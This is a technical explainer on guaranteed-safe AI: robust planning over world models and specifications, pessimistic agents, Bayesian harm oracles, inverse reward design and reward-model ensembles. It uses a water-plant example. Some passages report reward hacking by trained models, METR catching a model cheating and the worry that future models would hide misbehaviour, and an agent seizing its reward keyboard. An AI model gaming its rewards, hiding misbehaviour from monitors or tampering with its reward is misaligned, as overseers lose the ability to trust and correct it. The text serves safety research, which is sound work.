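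Developers can also limit a system to narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. These rules involve few quantities and don't need a general definition of harm. They can still leave gaps, since a thief with a stolen password has the right credentials, and a dangerous sequence may be missing from the list of pathogens. For more complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Engineers can define a collision, for example, even if they can't define what it means for a car to recognise every object correctly. That makes some rules easier to write, but a general-purpose assistant would still need a broad definition of harm.

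AI systems could help by criticising specifications and generating cases where two candidate versions give different verdicts. This seems most useful for edge cases, because people can look at a concrete example, such as the bombed refugee camp, and decide which verdict they want. It could also expose a bad proxy, if one version measures speed and the other measures journey time. But if every version omits the same poison, they will all classify the poisoned water as safe. An AI critic could still notice the omission, but only if it recognises the poison as harmful. Wang and colleagues warn that models and the evaluators that train them can develop shared blind spots.

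### The sign after execution

When a planner exploits a gap in the safety specification, the plan goes as predicted and passes every check. Monitoring raises no alarm, as with plan C at the water plant, so someone has to judge whether the outcome is harmful.

Pan and colleagues tested whether three automatic detectors could find bad agents without access to the intended reward. Each detector compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent whose results were acceptable. The test covered five problems and measured how often each detector rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50%. Each detector did well on some problems but scored below 60% on at least one.

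The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly overt. METR considers this partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

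## Why does planning for the worst of many world models stop only the first failure?

A developer who doesn't trust any single world model can use worst-case planning, which approves a plan only if it passes under every model in a chosen set, U. A planner could then get a harmful plan approved through model exploitation only by finding an error that all the models share. But every model's forecast is checked against the same safety specification, so adding more models, even accurate ones, doesn't close a gap in the specification.

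### Robust Markov decision processes

The method comes from work on *Markov decision processes*, a standard way to describe a series of decisions. Such a process has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of reaching each next state given the current state and action. People usually have to estimate these probabilities from limited data. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a policy may do well under the estimated probabilities but not under slightly different ones.

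Work on "robust" versions of the problem goes back to 1973 and has been an active field since the mid-2000s. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) showed how to build a policy that withstands errors in the transition probabilities. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, summarise both methods as considering the worst return within some error tolerance. In symbols, the planner looks for the policy π that achieves

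max over π of (min over M in U of R(π, M))

where R is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

A 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues with the same main title, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game. An agent picks actions, and an opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities from U that leave the agent with the least reward. Nature can't change the reward function, which the survey defines just as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Grand-Clément treats uncertain rewards as a separate extension.

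A safety check can use the same idea in two forms:

- **Yes or no:** approve plan a only if S(M(a)) = "safe" for every M in U.
- **Probability:** approve policy π only if, under every M in U, the outcome meets S with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk that the developer will tolerate.

The probability form resembles what Suilen and colleagues call a reach-avoid objective, in which the agent must reach a target without entering certain bad states. Nature can change the odds of entering a bad state but not which states count as bad.

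Nobody can predict human behaviour exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a set of models for it. The world model could list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier would then check the specification against all of them. At the water plant, the models might cover every level of demand from an empty town to every tap running at once.

Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst model in a set can be NP-hard even for a single fixed policy, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore often assume that the odds in each state can vary independently. If one unknown water temperature affects two tanks, this assumption adds models in which one tank is hot and the other is cold. The enlarged set still contains all the original models, so it still protects against the same model errors, but the added models can cause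 the check to reject more plans.

### Why the guarantee stops at the written rule

The argument for the yes-or-no form has four steps:

1. The check approves plan a only if S(M(a)) = "safe" for every M in U.
2. Suppose U contains M*, the true model. Then S(M*(a)) = "safe" for every approved plan, so its real outcome meets the written rule.
3. A plan that looks safe only because of a model error has a real outcome that the rule forbids. The check therefore rejects it.
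4. A plan is harmful if S*(M*(a)) = "harm". If a harmful plan passes, its outcome is acceptable under S and harmful under S*, which makes it a specification gap.

The argument depends on U containing M*, which nobody can confirm directly. The planner might still overestimate how much a plan will save, but that error wastes money without making the water unsafe.

The intended standard, S*, appears in the definition of harm but not in the approval rule. Two towns could have identical plants, the same chlorine rule and the same set of models, even if cloudy water is unacceptable to residents of only one of them. The check would approve the same plans in both towns, so its result can't depend on what the residents consider harmful. Adding the same model to both sets would change both lists of approved plans in the same way.

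This remains true for the largest possible set. The top approach in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of world models uses no particular world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. A plan that met this standard would keep chlorine within the limit in every world, but it could still poison the town with something else.

Experience doesn't fix a gap in the safety specification either. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, but the policy has to work whichever action leads to the good state. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random, which leads to the good state half the time. With memory, it can choose at random once, observe the result, and reach the good state every time after that. But only the effects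 of the actions are uncertain, not the rewards. If the designers had given the reward of 1 to the bad state by mistake, the policy with memory would reach that state almost every time instead of half the time.

### Displacement

At the water plant, if U contains the original faulty model and the true one, the check rejects plans B and E but approves C and D. The planner then picks D, as it did when the engineers replaced the faulty model with a perfect one.

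Worst-case planning spares the engineers from having to know which of the two models is right. But the harm now comes from a plan that exploits the specification instead of one that exploits the model, which can be called *displacement*. Once the set of models U contains the true one, every harmful plan that still passes does so because of a gap in the specification.

These gaps existed before worst-case planning was applied. Plan D already passed, but the planner chose plan B because it saved more. How much the method helps depends on how the system chooses among the plans that pass. Suppose 10,000 plans pass under a single model, of which 900 exploit model errors, 100 exploit specification gaps and 9,000 are harmless. Worst-case planning removes the 900. If it keeps all the harmless plans, a system that picks at random causes harm about 1% of the time instead of 10%. But a planner that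 picks the plan with the largest saving will still cause harm every time if one of the 100 saves more than any harmless plan.

Displacement can also make the harm harder to detect. If U contained only the faulty model, a by-product sensor would show that plan D wasn't going as predicted. When U includes the true model, the same readings match one of the approved forecasts, so a monitor that looks for observations none of the models can explain would raise no alarm.

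### What the guaranteed-safe bound measures

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues has the same limitation. In the earlier case of ε = 0.001 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.905.

This figure is a lower bound on the probability that the plan meets S in the real world, which differs from the probability that the plan does no harm. Let g be the probability that the real outcome lies in a specification gap. Then:

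probability of no harm ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ − g

If g is 0.05, the bound falls from 0.905 to 0.855. For plan C, g is 1, so the bound is below zero and gives no assurance. Plan C is certain to do harm, even though a verifier could correctly report at least a 90.5% chance that it meets the chlorine rule. A better verifier or a larger set of models can't be used to estimate g without S*.

The remaining 0.095 isn't the probability of harm either, because some model errors don't affect whether the plan meets the rule, and a plan can break a strict rule without hurting anyone.

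Grand-Clément gives a similar result for sets of models built from data. If the set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the robust policy has at least a 95% chance of earning at least its worst-case return over the set. That return is still measured by the reward function the designers wrote.

Dalrymple and colleagues remark that even perfect physics isn't enough for safety. They are referring to missing facts about *initial conditions*, such as the state of human cells, rather than to values. They propose inferring these conditions from data and allowing cautiously for whatever remains unknown.

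Worst-case planning can help with that kind of uncertainty. U could include some models in which plan C's substitute is toxic and others in which it isn't. If the rule prohibited making people ill, a single model that predicted illness would be enough to reject plan C. But under the chlorine rule, plan C passes in both kinds of model.

### Can caution close a gap by accident?

A cautious check may reject a harmful plan for the wrong reason. Suppose the engineers add a model in which plan C's substitute releases chlorine from deposits in the pipes, pushing the tap water over the limit. Plan C then fails the check. If another added model predicts excess chlorine under plan D, only plan A is left and the town gets clean water. This could happen fairly often, because harmful plans may be unusual and learned models tend to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations. With enough models, one of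 them may predict that a harmful plan breaks the rule.

But the check rejects plan C because of a chlorine forecast, while the danger comes from the toxic substitute. The planner could reduce the chlorine dose until the plan passes under the added model too. The substitute would be just as toxic, and the planner would prefer this version to plan A if it saved more than 10.

The accidental protection could also disappear as the engineers learn more. If they inspect the pipes and find no deposits, they have good reason to remove the added model. Plan C will then pass again, so the more accurate set of models would make the town less safe.

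Adding more models doesn't make the protection reliable. For any plan, including plan A, someone can invent a model that predicts excess chlorine, so every plan would fail under some model in a large enough set. To choose models that rule out C and D but not A, the engineers would already have to know that C and D are harmful, in which case they could put that in the rule.

### Pessimism about rewards

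So far, the models in U have predicted what happens, while a fixed rule or reward function has evaluated the result. Cohen and Hutter design an agent whose hypotheses each predict its rewards as well as its observations. The agent ranks the hypotheses by their probability given its experience, and takes them from the top until they cover a chosen share β of the total probability, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward under those hypotheses. It can also let a mentor, who may be a human, choose an action. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero.

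The main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the first release of a toxic substitute into a town's water. For any such event, the agent has a hypothesis that matches the true one until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can distinguish the two hypotheses, so their relative probability stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the zero-reward hypothesis. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or asks the mentor.

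The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true hypothesis and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward hypothesis divided by w. For example, if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long period of actions chosen by the mentor could make w much larger in practice. The agent's hypotheses also have to be complex enough to detect the event, and with a rich set of hypotheses nobody can run the agent as defined.

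This does protect against some specification gaps. Nobody has to describe the toxic substitute or know that it is toxic. Cohen and Hutter's agent has this protection because, unlike a robust Markov decision process with a fixed reward function, it is uncertain about what will be rewarded.

However, the theorem applies to an event because it is new, whether or not it is harmful, so it covers the first use of a better filter as well as the first release of a poison. If the plant had already released plan D's by-product and the rewards had continued, that experience would rule out the zero-reward hypothesis, and the theorem would not stop the agent from releasing it again. The designers' judgement of harm affects the agent mainly through the mentor. As β approaches 1, it becomes almost certain that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take. But a mentor who didn't know the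 by-product was toxic might release it.

Cohen and Hutter also informally discuss an agent whose operator types its reward at a keyboard. One hypothesis is that the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and another is that it is whatever number someone enters. Both fit the data while the operator types honestly. An agent that took both seriously would see little worst-case value in seizing the keyboard, since this probably wouldn't satisfy the operator. But the theorems assume only that the hypotheses include the process that really produces the rewards. Here the reward really is whatever number someone enters, so the assumption doesn't ensure that the agent also considers the operator's satisfaction.

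### The Bayesian oracle

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that estimates the risk of harm from another agent's actions and blocks those above a limit. The paper compares the system to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The committee's highest risk estimate can't be lower than the correct member's estimate. The system considers only theories that fit the evidence well enough to be plausible.

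The method ranks the theories by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Its risk estimate is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never lower than the true risk.

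Suppose two theories both predict that plan C will put its substitute in the tap water. The first has a 90% probability and counts only excess chlorine as harm, so it gives a 1% risk. The second has a 10% probability and counts any poisoning, so it gives a 95% risk. The weighted average is about 10%, so the plan would pass a 20% limit. With α = 0.05, the system keeps both theories, uses the 95% estimate and blocks the plan. With α = 0.2, it drops the less probable theory and approves the plan.

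In this example, planning for the worst theory closes a specification gap because the theories contain different interpretations of harm. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by assuming that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the probabilities of the theories reflect any ambiguity in the wording. But they also describe a simpler version in which each theory predicts the next state and one fixed function gives the probability that this state is harmful. If that function ignores poison, every theory will underestimate the risk of plan C, and taking the highest estimate won't help.

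Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for data sampled independently from a fixed source, but it requires that no two theories predict the same data. Two theories that differ only on whether poison counts as harm predict the same data unless the data include reports of harm, so this bound doesn't cover their disagreement. The bound based on α has no such requirement. However, more data without such reports won't show which interpretation is correct, so the protection depends on the correct one having a high enough probability from the start.

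Reports of harm could help, but the system must also distinguish harm from *recorded* harm. While the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well, and a small enough α will probably keep both in consideration. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the system could block the first attempt. Once the records are wrong, new data will favour the theory about recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the design of a process that supplies information about harm. They also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in a learned risk estimator.

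The experiment tested uncertainty about the world but not about what counts as harm. An agent made up to 25 choices among ten options, each with a random reward, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a fixed threshold. The guardrail had to infer the hidden values that determined the rewards, but it was given the definition of an explosion. With α near 0, it blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent.

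For comparison, Bengio and colleagues gave one guardrail the true values, so its model was perfect. It still allowed frequent explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because its rule didn't limit the total risk. Taking a 10% risk 25 times leads to an explosion about 93% of the time.

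## Can the worst-case method be applied to the specification instead?

A developer can apply the same caution to the safety specification by checking each plan against a set of candidate specifications, V:

approve plan a only if S(M(a)) = "safe" for every S in V

Suppose the world model predicts each plan's outcome correctly and V contains the intended standard, S*. Then the real outcome of every approved plan is acceptable under S*, so no approved plan does harm. This proof is the same as the one for sets of models, except that the model and the specification are swapped.

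The method can work even if V doesn't contain S*, as long as every harmful outcome violates at least one candidate. Suppose the water plant's engineers have a perfect model and three candidate rules. One limits only chlorine, one limits chlorine and by-products, and one limits chlorine and toxic substitutes. None matches the intended standard. But the by-product rule rejects plan D, the substitute rule rejects plan C, and all three reject B and E, so only plan A passes every rule.

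Plan B would still pass under the original faulty model, as it did when the engineers corrected only the rule. To guard against both faults, they can require a plan to pass under every pairing of a model from U with a rule from V. With ten models and ten rules, each plan would need 100 checks.

If one candidate rule requires fluoride in the water and another forbids it, every plan fails until somebody decides which rule to drop. The engineers also need rules that exclude dangers they haven't thought of.

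### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to generate such candidates. The robot treats the designer's reward function as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition, and interprets it in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function doesn't mention lava. Her choice is evidence of how she feels about grass, because a reward function that favoured grass would have sent the robot along different routes. It isn't evidence of how she feels about lava, because in a world without lava, a reward function that penalises it leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it.

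The inference assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the situations they expect:

probability that Alice writes r, if she wants r* ∝ exp(β × G)

Here G is the average amount of the intended reward r* that a robot would earn in the expected environment by following r, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible r*, given the r that Alice wrote. Calculating this exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function she could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour in the expected environment.

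The robot then draws a sample of likely reward functions and picks the route with the best worst-case reward. Suppose each step scores −1, a four-step route crosses one patch of lava and an eight-step route avoids it. The sample gives lava three equally likely values, −20, 0 and +20. In the worst case the short route scores −24 and the long one −8, so the robot takes the long route. A robot that averaged over the three values would score lava as 0 and drive through it.

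Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grid maps. The design maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared how often their robot touched lava with the rate for a robot that followed the written reward literally. With their method, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava-like cells when it had two sensors that always agreed on the design maps but disagreed on the test maps. Alice's reward used only one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well during design, so the robot went to a target on which both agreed. The omitted lava and the unreliable sensor correspond to two of the main sources of specification gaps.

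In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each cell instead of a terrain label, and the simulated designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, although nobody had given it a way to recognise lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

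No human designers took part. The formula assumes that a designer's mistakes are random, but a real designer might make the same mistake repeatedly. The set of possible reward functions also has to include something close to the intended one. For example, if the robot recognised terrain only by its red, green and blue values, a simple weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express what Alice wants.

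Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point. Adding 10 to every reward under one candidate doesn't change its best route, but it can change which candidate gives the lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the typical behaviour on the design maps worked best. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, much as the definitions of harm depended on a baseline.

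At the water plant, the engineers wrote the chlorine rule with the usual chemicals in mind. A rule that also banned unfamiliar substitutes would have produced the same behaviour with those chemicals, so inverse reward design would keep it as a candidate and the planner would avoid plan C. The planner would also avoid a harmless new filter, just as the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer in such cases. But if plan D's by-product had already been common when the engineers wrote the rule, and limiting it would have changed the dosing, then under this method the omission would count as evidence that the engineers didn't mind the by-product.

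*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several reward functions, each written for a different environment, and treats them all as evidence about one intended reward. This helps if one of the environments contains the danger.

### Ensembles of learned reward models

Developers of language models usually train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers, rather than write a reward function by hand. An *ensemble* of several reward models is a natural form of V, since an answer that gets too high a score from one may not get one from the others.

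In a large early test, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then trained each one further with five different seeds per task to produce five reward models. The 25 largest reward models for summarising Reddit posts were nearly equally accurate on ordinary data, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two that came from different original models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

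The researchers averaged the scores of five reward models at a time to pick the best of several summaries. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the language model without this selection.

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same original training | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate original training | 90.0% |

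Taking the lowest of the five scores is closest to worst-case planning, but overall it did worse than the other ways of combining them. It did slightly better than averaging only with the smaller models on the summarising task. Reward models have the same problem with reference points, because training on comparisons determines each model's scores for a question only up to an added constant. Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective to make the lowest score meaningful.

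Ensembles didn't stop reward hacking when the researchers trained a language model to earn high scores. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. In a second task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. In a third task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble missed these hacks because its members made similar errors, so even the lowest score was too high.

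Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push answers so far from the original data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The larger reward model they used as a judge was trained on the same preference data, and it detected less reward hacking than a separate language model that wasn't trained on those data.

Recent work also suggests that it matters whether reward models err independently. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that use less compute, whose members share most of one network. In one comparison, members with small trainable additions inside the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final scoring layer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Gleave and Irving that disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors, partly because the reward models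 all came from one language model. An operator therefore can't assume that an answer is good just because the reward models agree on it.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), by contrast, the policy quickly found answers that fooled some members of the ensemble but not all. A worst-case rule should catch many of these, while an average might not. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a worst-case reward that it derives mathematically, and reports better worst-case performance than ORPO, an earlier method, in several environments. Such a method still has to define a set of possible rewards, and its guarantee doesn't cover an intended reward outside that set.

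Using AI judges instead of people to label the training data doesn't necessarily make reward models' errors more independent. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels inherits the judge's blind spots. Five reward models trained on one judge's labels would therefore share them.

### What can refute a specification?

A world model makes predictions that measurements can contradict. If the model forecasts chlorine within the limit and a working sensor reads twice the limit, the forecast was wrong. A specification makes no predictions, so measurements can't test it this way. A sensor can measure how much by-product is in the water, but not whether that amount is acceptable.

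Even if people fall ill after drinking the water, the medical records show only that the by-product causes illness. The engineers will probably conclude that the chlorine rule was inadequate, but they also rely on their judgement that making people ill is bad.

Measurements alone can therefore remove a model from U, at least if it wrongly predicts something the plant has already done, but to test a rule in V, the engineers have to ask people what they think of an outcome or watch what people choose. A complaint about cloudy water is also an observation, but it counts against the rule only if complaints reflect what residents care about.

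Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on such assumptions. They explain a person's behaviour by combining a reward function, which represents what she wants, with a decision procedure, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with some decision procedure that produces the same actions.

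Suppose a resident always chooses filtered water. She may want clean water and choose well, want dirty water and consistently choose the worst option for getting it, or want nothing and act from habit. Each explanation predicts all her choices, so watching her for longer won't show which is correct.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding a few lines to a program that predicts the resident's behaviour turns it into the explanation that she wants nothing and acts from habit. A realistic explanation would need more detail about her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue that this makes the realistic explanation longer, but they don't prove it.

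They do prove that, in any reasonable programming language, reversing both the wants and the decision procedure makes the program very little longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish the realistic explanation from one in which the resident wants the exact opposite. The shortest program for predicting people might work by representing their wants and decisions, but that would only make the realistic explanation about as short as the others, not shorter.

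This creates a problem for worst-case planning over specifications. If V contains every reward function that fits people's behaviour, it contains every possible reward function, and any plan will do badly under some of them. To narrow V, developers need assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rationally they act, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Developers can't infer these assumptions from observed behaviour.

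### Separating wants from beliefs

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money, and think Bob doesn't have those cards because the odds are against it. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he does have them because he is playing confidently. These goals are exact opposites, but each would lead her to call when combined with a different belief.

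Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to infer a person's false beliefs from her actions. They assume that someone whose actions work poorly in the real world may be acting almost perfectly given her beliefs about how it works. They first observe her doing tasks with known goals and search for the beliefs that would make her actions most sensible. They can then use these beliefs to interpret her actions when her goal is unknown.

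One task isn't enough, because anything she does can be explained by supposing she believes every action leads straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming her beliefs are fairly close to reality, which helped when her errors were consistent.

The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. The researchers compared these attempts with 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that the players' actions made more sense in a slower game with weaker forces. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, which fits their frequent crashes.

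An assistant then used the inferred beliefs to work out where a player was trying to go, and chose the thruster that would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The experiment shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. A player might understand gravity but react too slowly, which could look like a belief that the game runs slower than it does. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan with a simplified model even when they know the real one.

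In a separate test on a small grid, simulated users had false beliefs about which way each button moved them. A standard method that assumed the users' beliefs were true inferred the wrong goals. The new method first learned the beliefs from known goals and then inferred new goals accurately. A variant that learned goals and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the new method. A developer can therefore correct for false beliefs if some of a person's goals are already known, but learning both from scratch is much harder.

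Without this correction, a system may record a false belief as a preference. Suppose residents avoid water from a new filter because they wrongly believe it contains lead. A system that assumes they know the facts would infer that they dislike clean water. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If residents drink plan C's toxic substitute because nobody has told them what it is, the system would infer that the substitute is acceptable. The residents' error about the world then becomes a gap in the safety specification, which a perfect world model won't remove.

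### Do modest assumptions solve the problem?

People often agree when they infer what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions, and hope that a few of these assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer people's wants. For example, if we assume that people usually try to get what they want and often succeed, someone who always chooses clean water is unlikely to want dirty water.

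Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the assumptions have to be. They show that a small bias in behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if an adversary chooses the bias. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so more accurate psychological models would lead to better specifications.

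The kind of error matters too. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the differences between types did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A method that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who judge an AI system's behaviour without seeing all of it, so their feedback depends on what they believe happened. If developers know exactly how these beliefs arise and affect the feedback, which is a strong assumption, they can recover the evaluator's values up to an ambiguity that disappears in some cases.

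Modest assumptions therefore seem adequate for familiar choices with visible results, such as whether to drink clear or cloudy water. They are less reliable for unfamiliar substances, about which people are more likely to have false beliefs or none. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can concentrate on whatever a learned reward overestimates, so a planner that searches for savings may favour these substances.

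Developers could include several assumptions about people when they build V. If one assumption is that residents may not know what is in their water, drinking the substitute no longer shows that they accept it. Some candidates will then reject plan C. But this assumption also weakens the evidence for harmless new chemicals, so the check would reject more good plans.

The engineers could instead tell residents what the substitute does and ask whether they accept it. This avoids recording a false belief as a preference, but only if the engineers know that the substitute is toxic. If their world model is wrong about that, they will describe the outcome incorrectly, and the residents may approve a rule that allows the toxic substitute.

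## Is exploiting a model error mathematically the same as exploiting a bad objective?

If the residents approve a rule because of the engineers' false forecast, an error in the world model becomes an error in the safety specification. Reinforcement learning theory has an exact version of this conversion, but it applies to reward functions rather than to rules that pass or fail a plan.

### Hackable rewards and exploitable models

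Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by their expected total reward, or value, J. Two reward functions are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the values under the two reward functions in the same environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same inequalities to two world models with one reward function, and calls a pair that satisfies them *exploitable*. In practice, one of the two models would be the real world.

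In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If its reward function counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward function counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, but among the eight possible sets of rooms to clean, a set with a higher score is never worse for the owner.

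### Rewriting a model error as a reward error

For a fixed policy, an error in the model is equivalent to an error in the reward. Let V(s) be the policy's value from state s under the wrong model M, and let M(s′|s,a) be the probability that M gives to next state s′ after action a. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Averaged over the policy's actions, V satisfies

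V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ M(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states. Adding and subtracting the same sum with the true model M* gives

V(s) = [r(s,a) + γ Σ (M − M*)(s′|s,a) V(s′)] + γ Σ M*(s′|s,a) V(s′)

This is the equation for the policy's real-world value if the reward is the part in square brackets. The equation has only one solution, so the policy's value under the wrong model equals its real-world value with that altered reward. The extra term measures how much the model overestimates the value of what follows the action.

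*MoMA* (2024), which presents a method for learning policies from recorded data, states an equivalent result that also covers infinite sets of states. *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2018) proves the result by following one model for some number of steps and then switching to the other. Each one-step delay in the switch changes the value slightly, and these changes add up to the whole error.

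Suppose the water plant can dose normally each day, which saves 0.6, or use a chlorine surge, which saves 1. The model predicts that the water always dilutes the surge. In reality, each surge has a 10% chance of contaminating the supply, which shuts the plant for good and ends the savings. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value under the wrong model | Real value | Bonus per surge that reproduces the model's value |
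|---|---|---|---|
| Never surge | 6 | 6 | None needed |
| Surge on half the days, at random | 8 | 5.52 | 0.72 |
| Always surge | 10 | 5.26 | 0.90 |

The model reverses the true ranking of the three policies. The planner will surge every day, which an observer could explain by either a false forecast or a correct forecast with a reward of 1.9 per surge.

The bonus depends on the policy because a shutdown loses more when the plant would otherwise have saved more. No single reward function reproduces all three of the model's values. In the real world, surging on half the days leads to the same discounted number of surges, normal days and closed days as tossing a weighted coin once, then either always surging (with probability 0.655) or never surging. A reward function that gives always surging a value of 10 and never surging a value of 6 must therefore give surging on half the days a value of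 8.62, but the model gives it 8.

A single altered reward can still reproduce the planner's final choice. If the engineers calculate the bonus from the policy that is best in the model, that policy is also best in the real world under the altered reward, because the same rearrangement works on the equation for the best policy. But the bonus works only for the original task. If a surge saved 2 instead of 1, the bonus would have to double.

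### Correcting the model through the reward

Developers can also use this identity in reverse by keeping the wrong model and adding a penalty to the reward. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) does this for policies trained only on recorded data. For the policy that always surges, the exact penalty is 0.47 per surge, but calculating it requires the policy's real value, which is what the engineers are trying to find out.

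Yu and colleagues therefore use a larger penalty, based on how wrong the model could be and how much value the error could affect. In the water plant this could be 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 per surge. Always surging would then appear to be worth only 1, so the planner would never surge. The penalised value is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the real one only if there is a reliable upper limit on the model's error for every state and action. In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate this limit with heuristics.

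Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, found a correction that doesn't change with the policy. They train a policy in a simulator and add a term to the reward for each step:

log(real probability of the step) − log(simulated probability of the step)

A step that is common in the simulator but rare in reality, such as moving through a wall, gets a large penalty. Two classifiers estimate this penalty by learning to distinguish simulated steps from a small number of real ones. The modified reward depends on the next state as well as the action, and the training objective also rewards variety in the policy's actions. The guarantee assumes that the best real-world policy earns about as much in the simulator as in reality.

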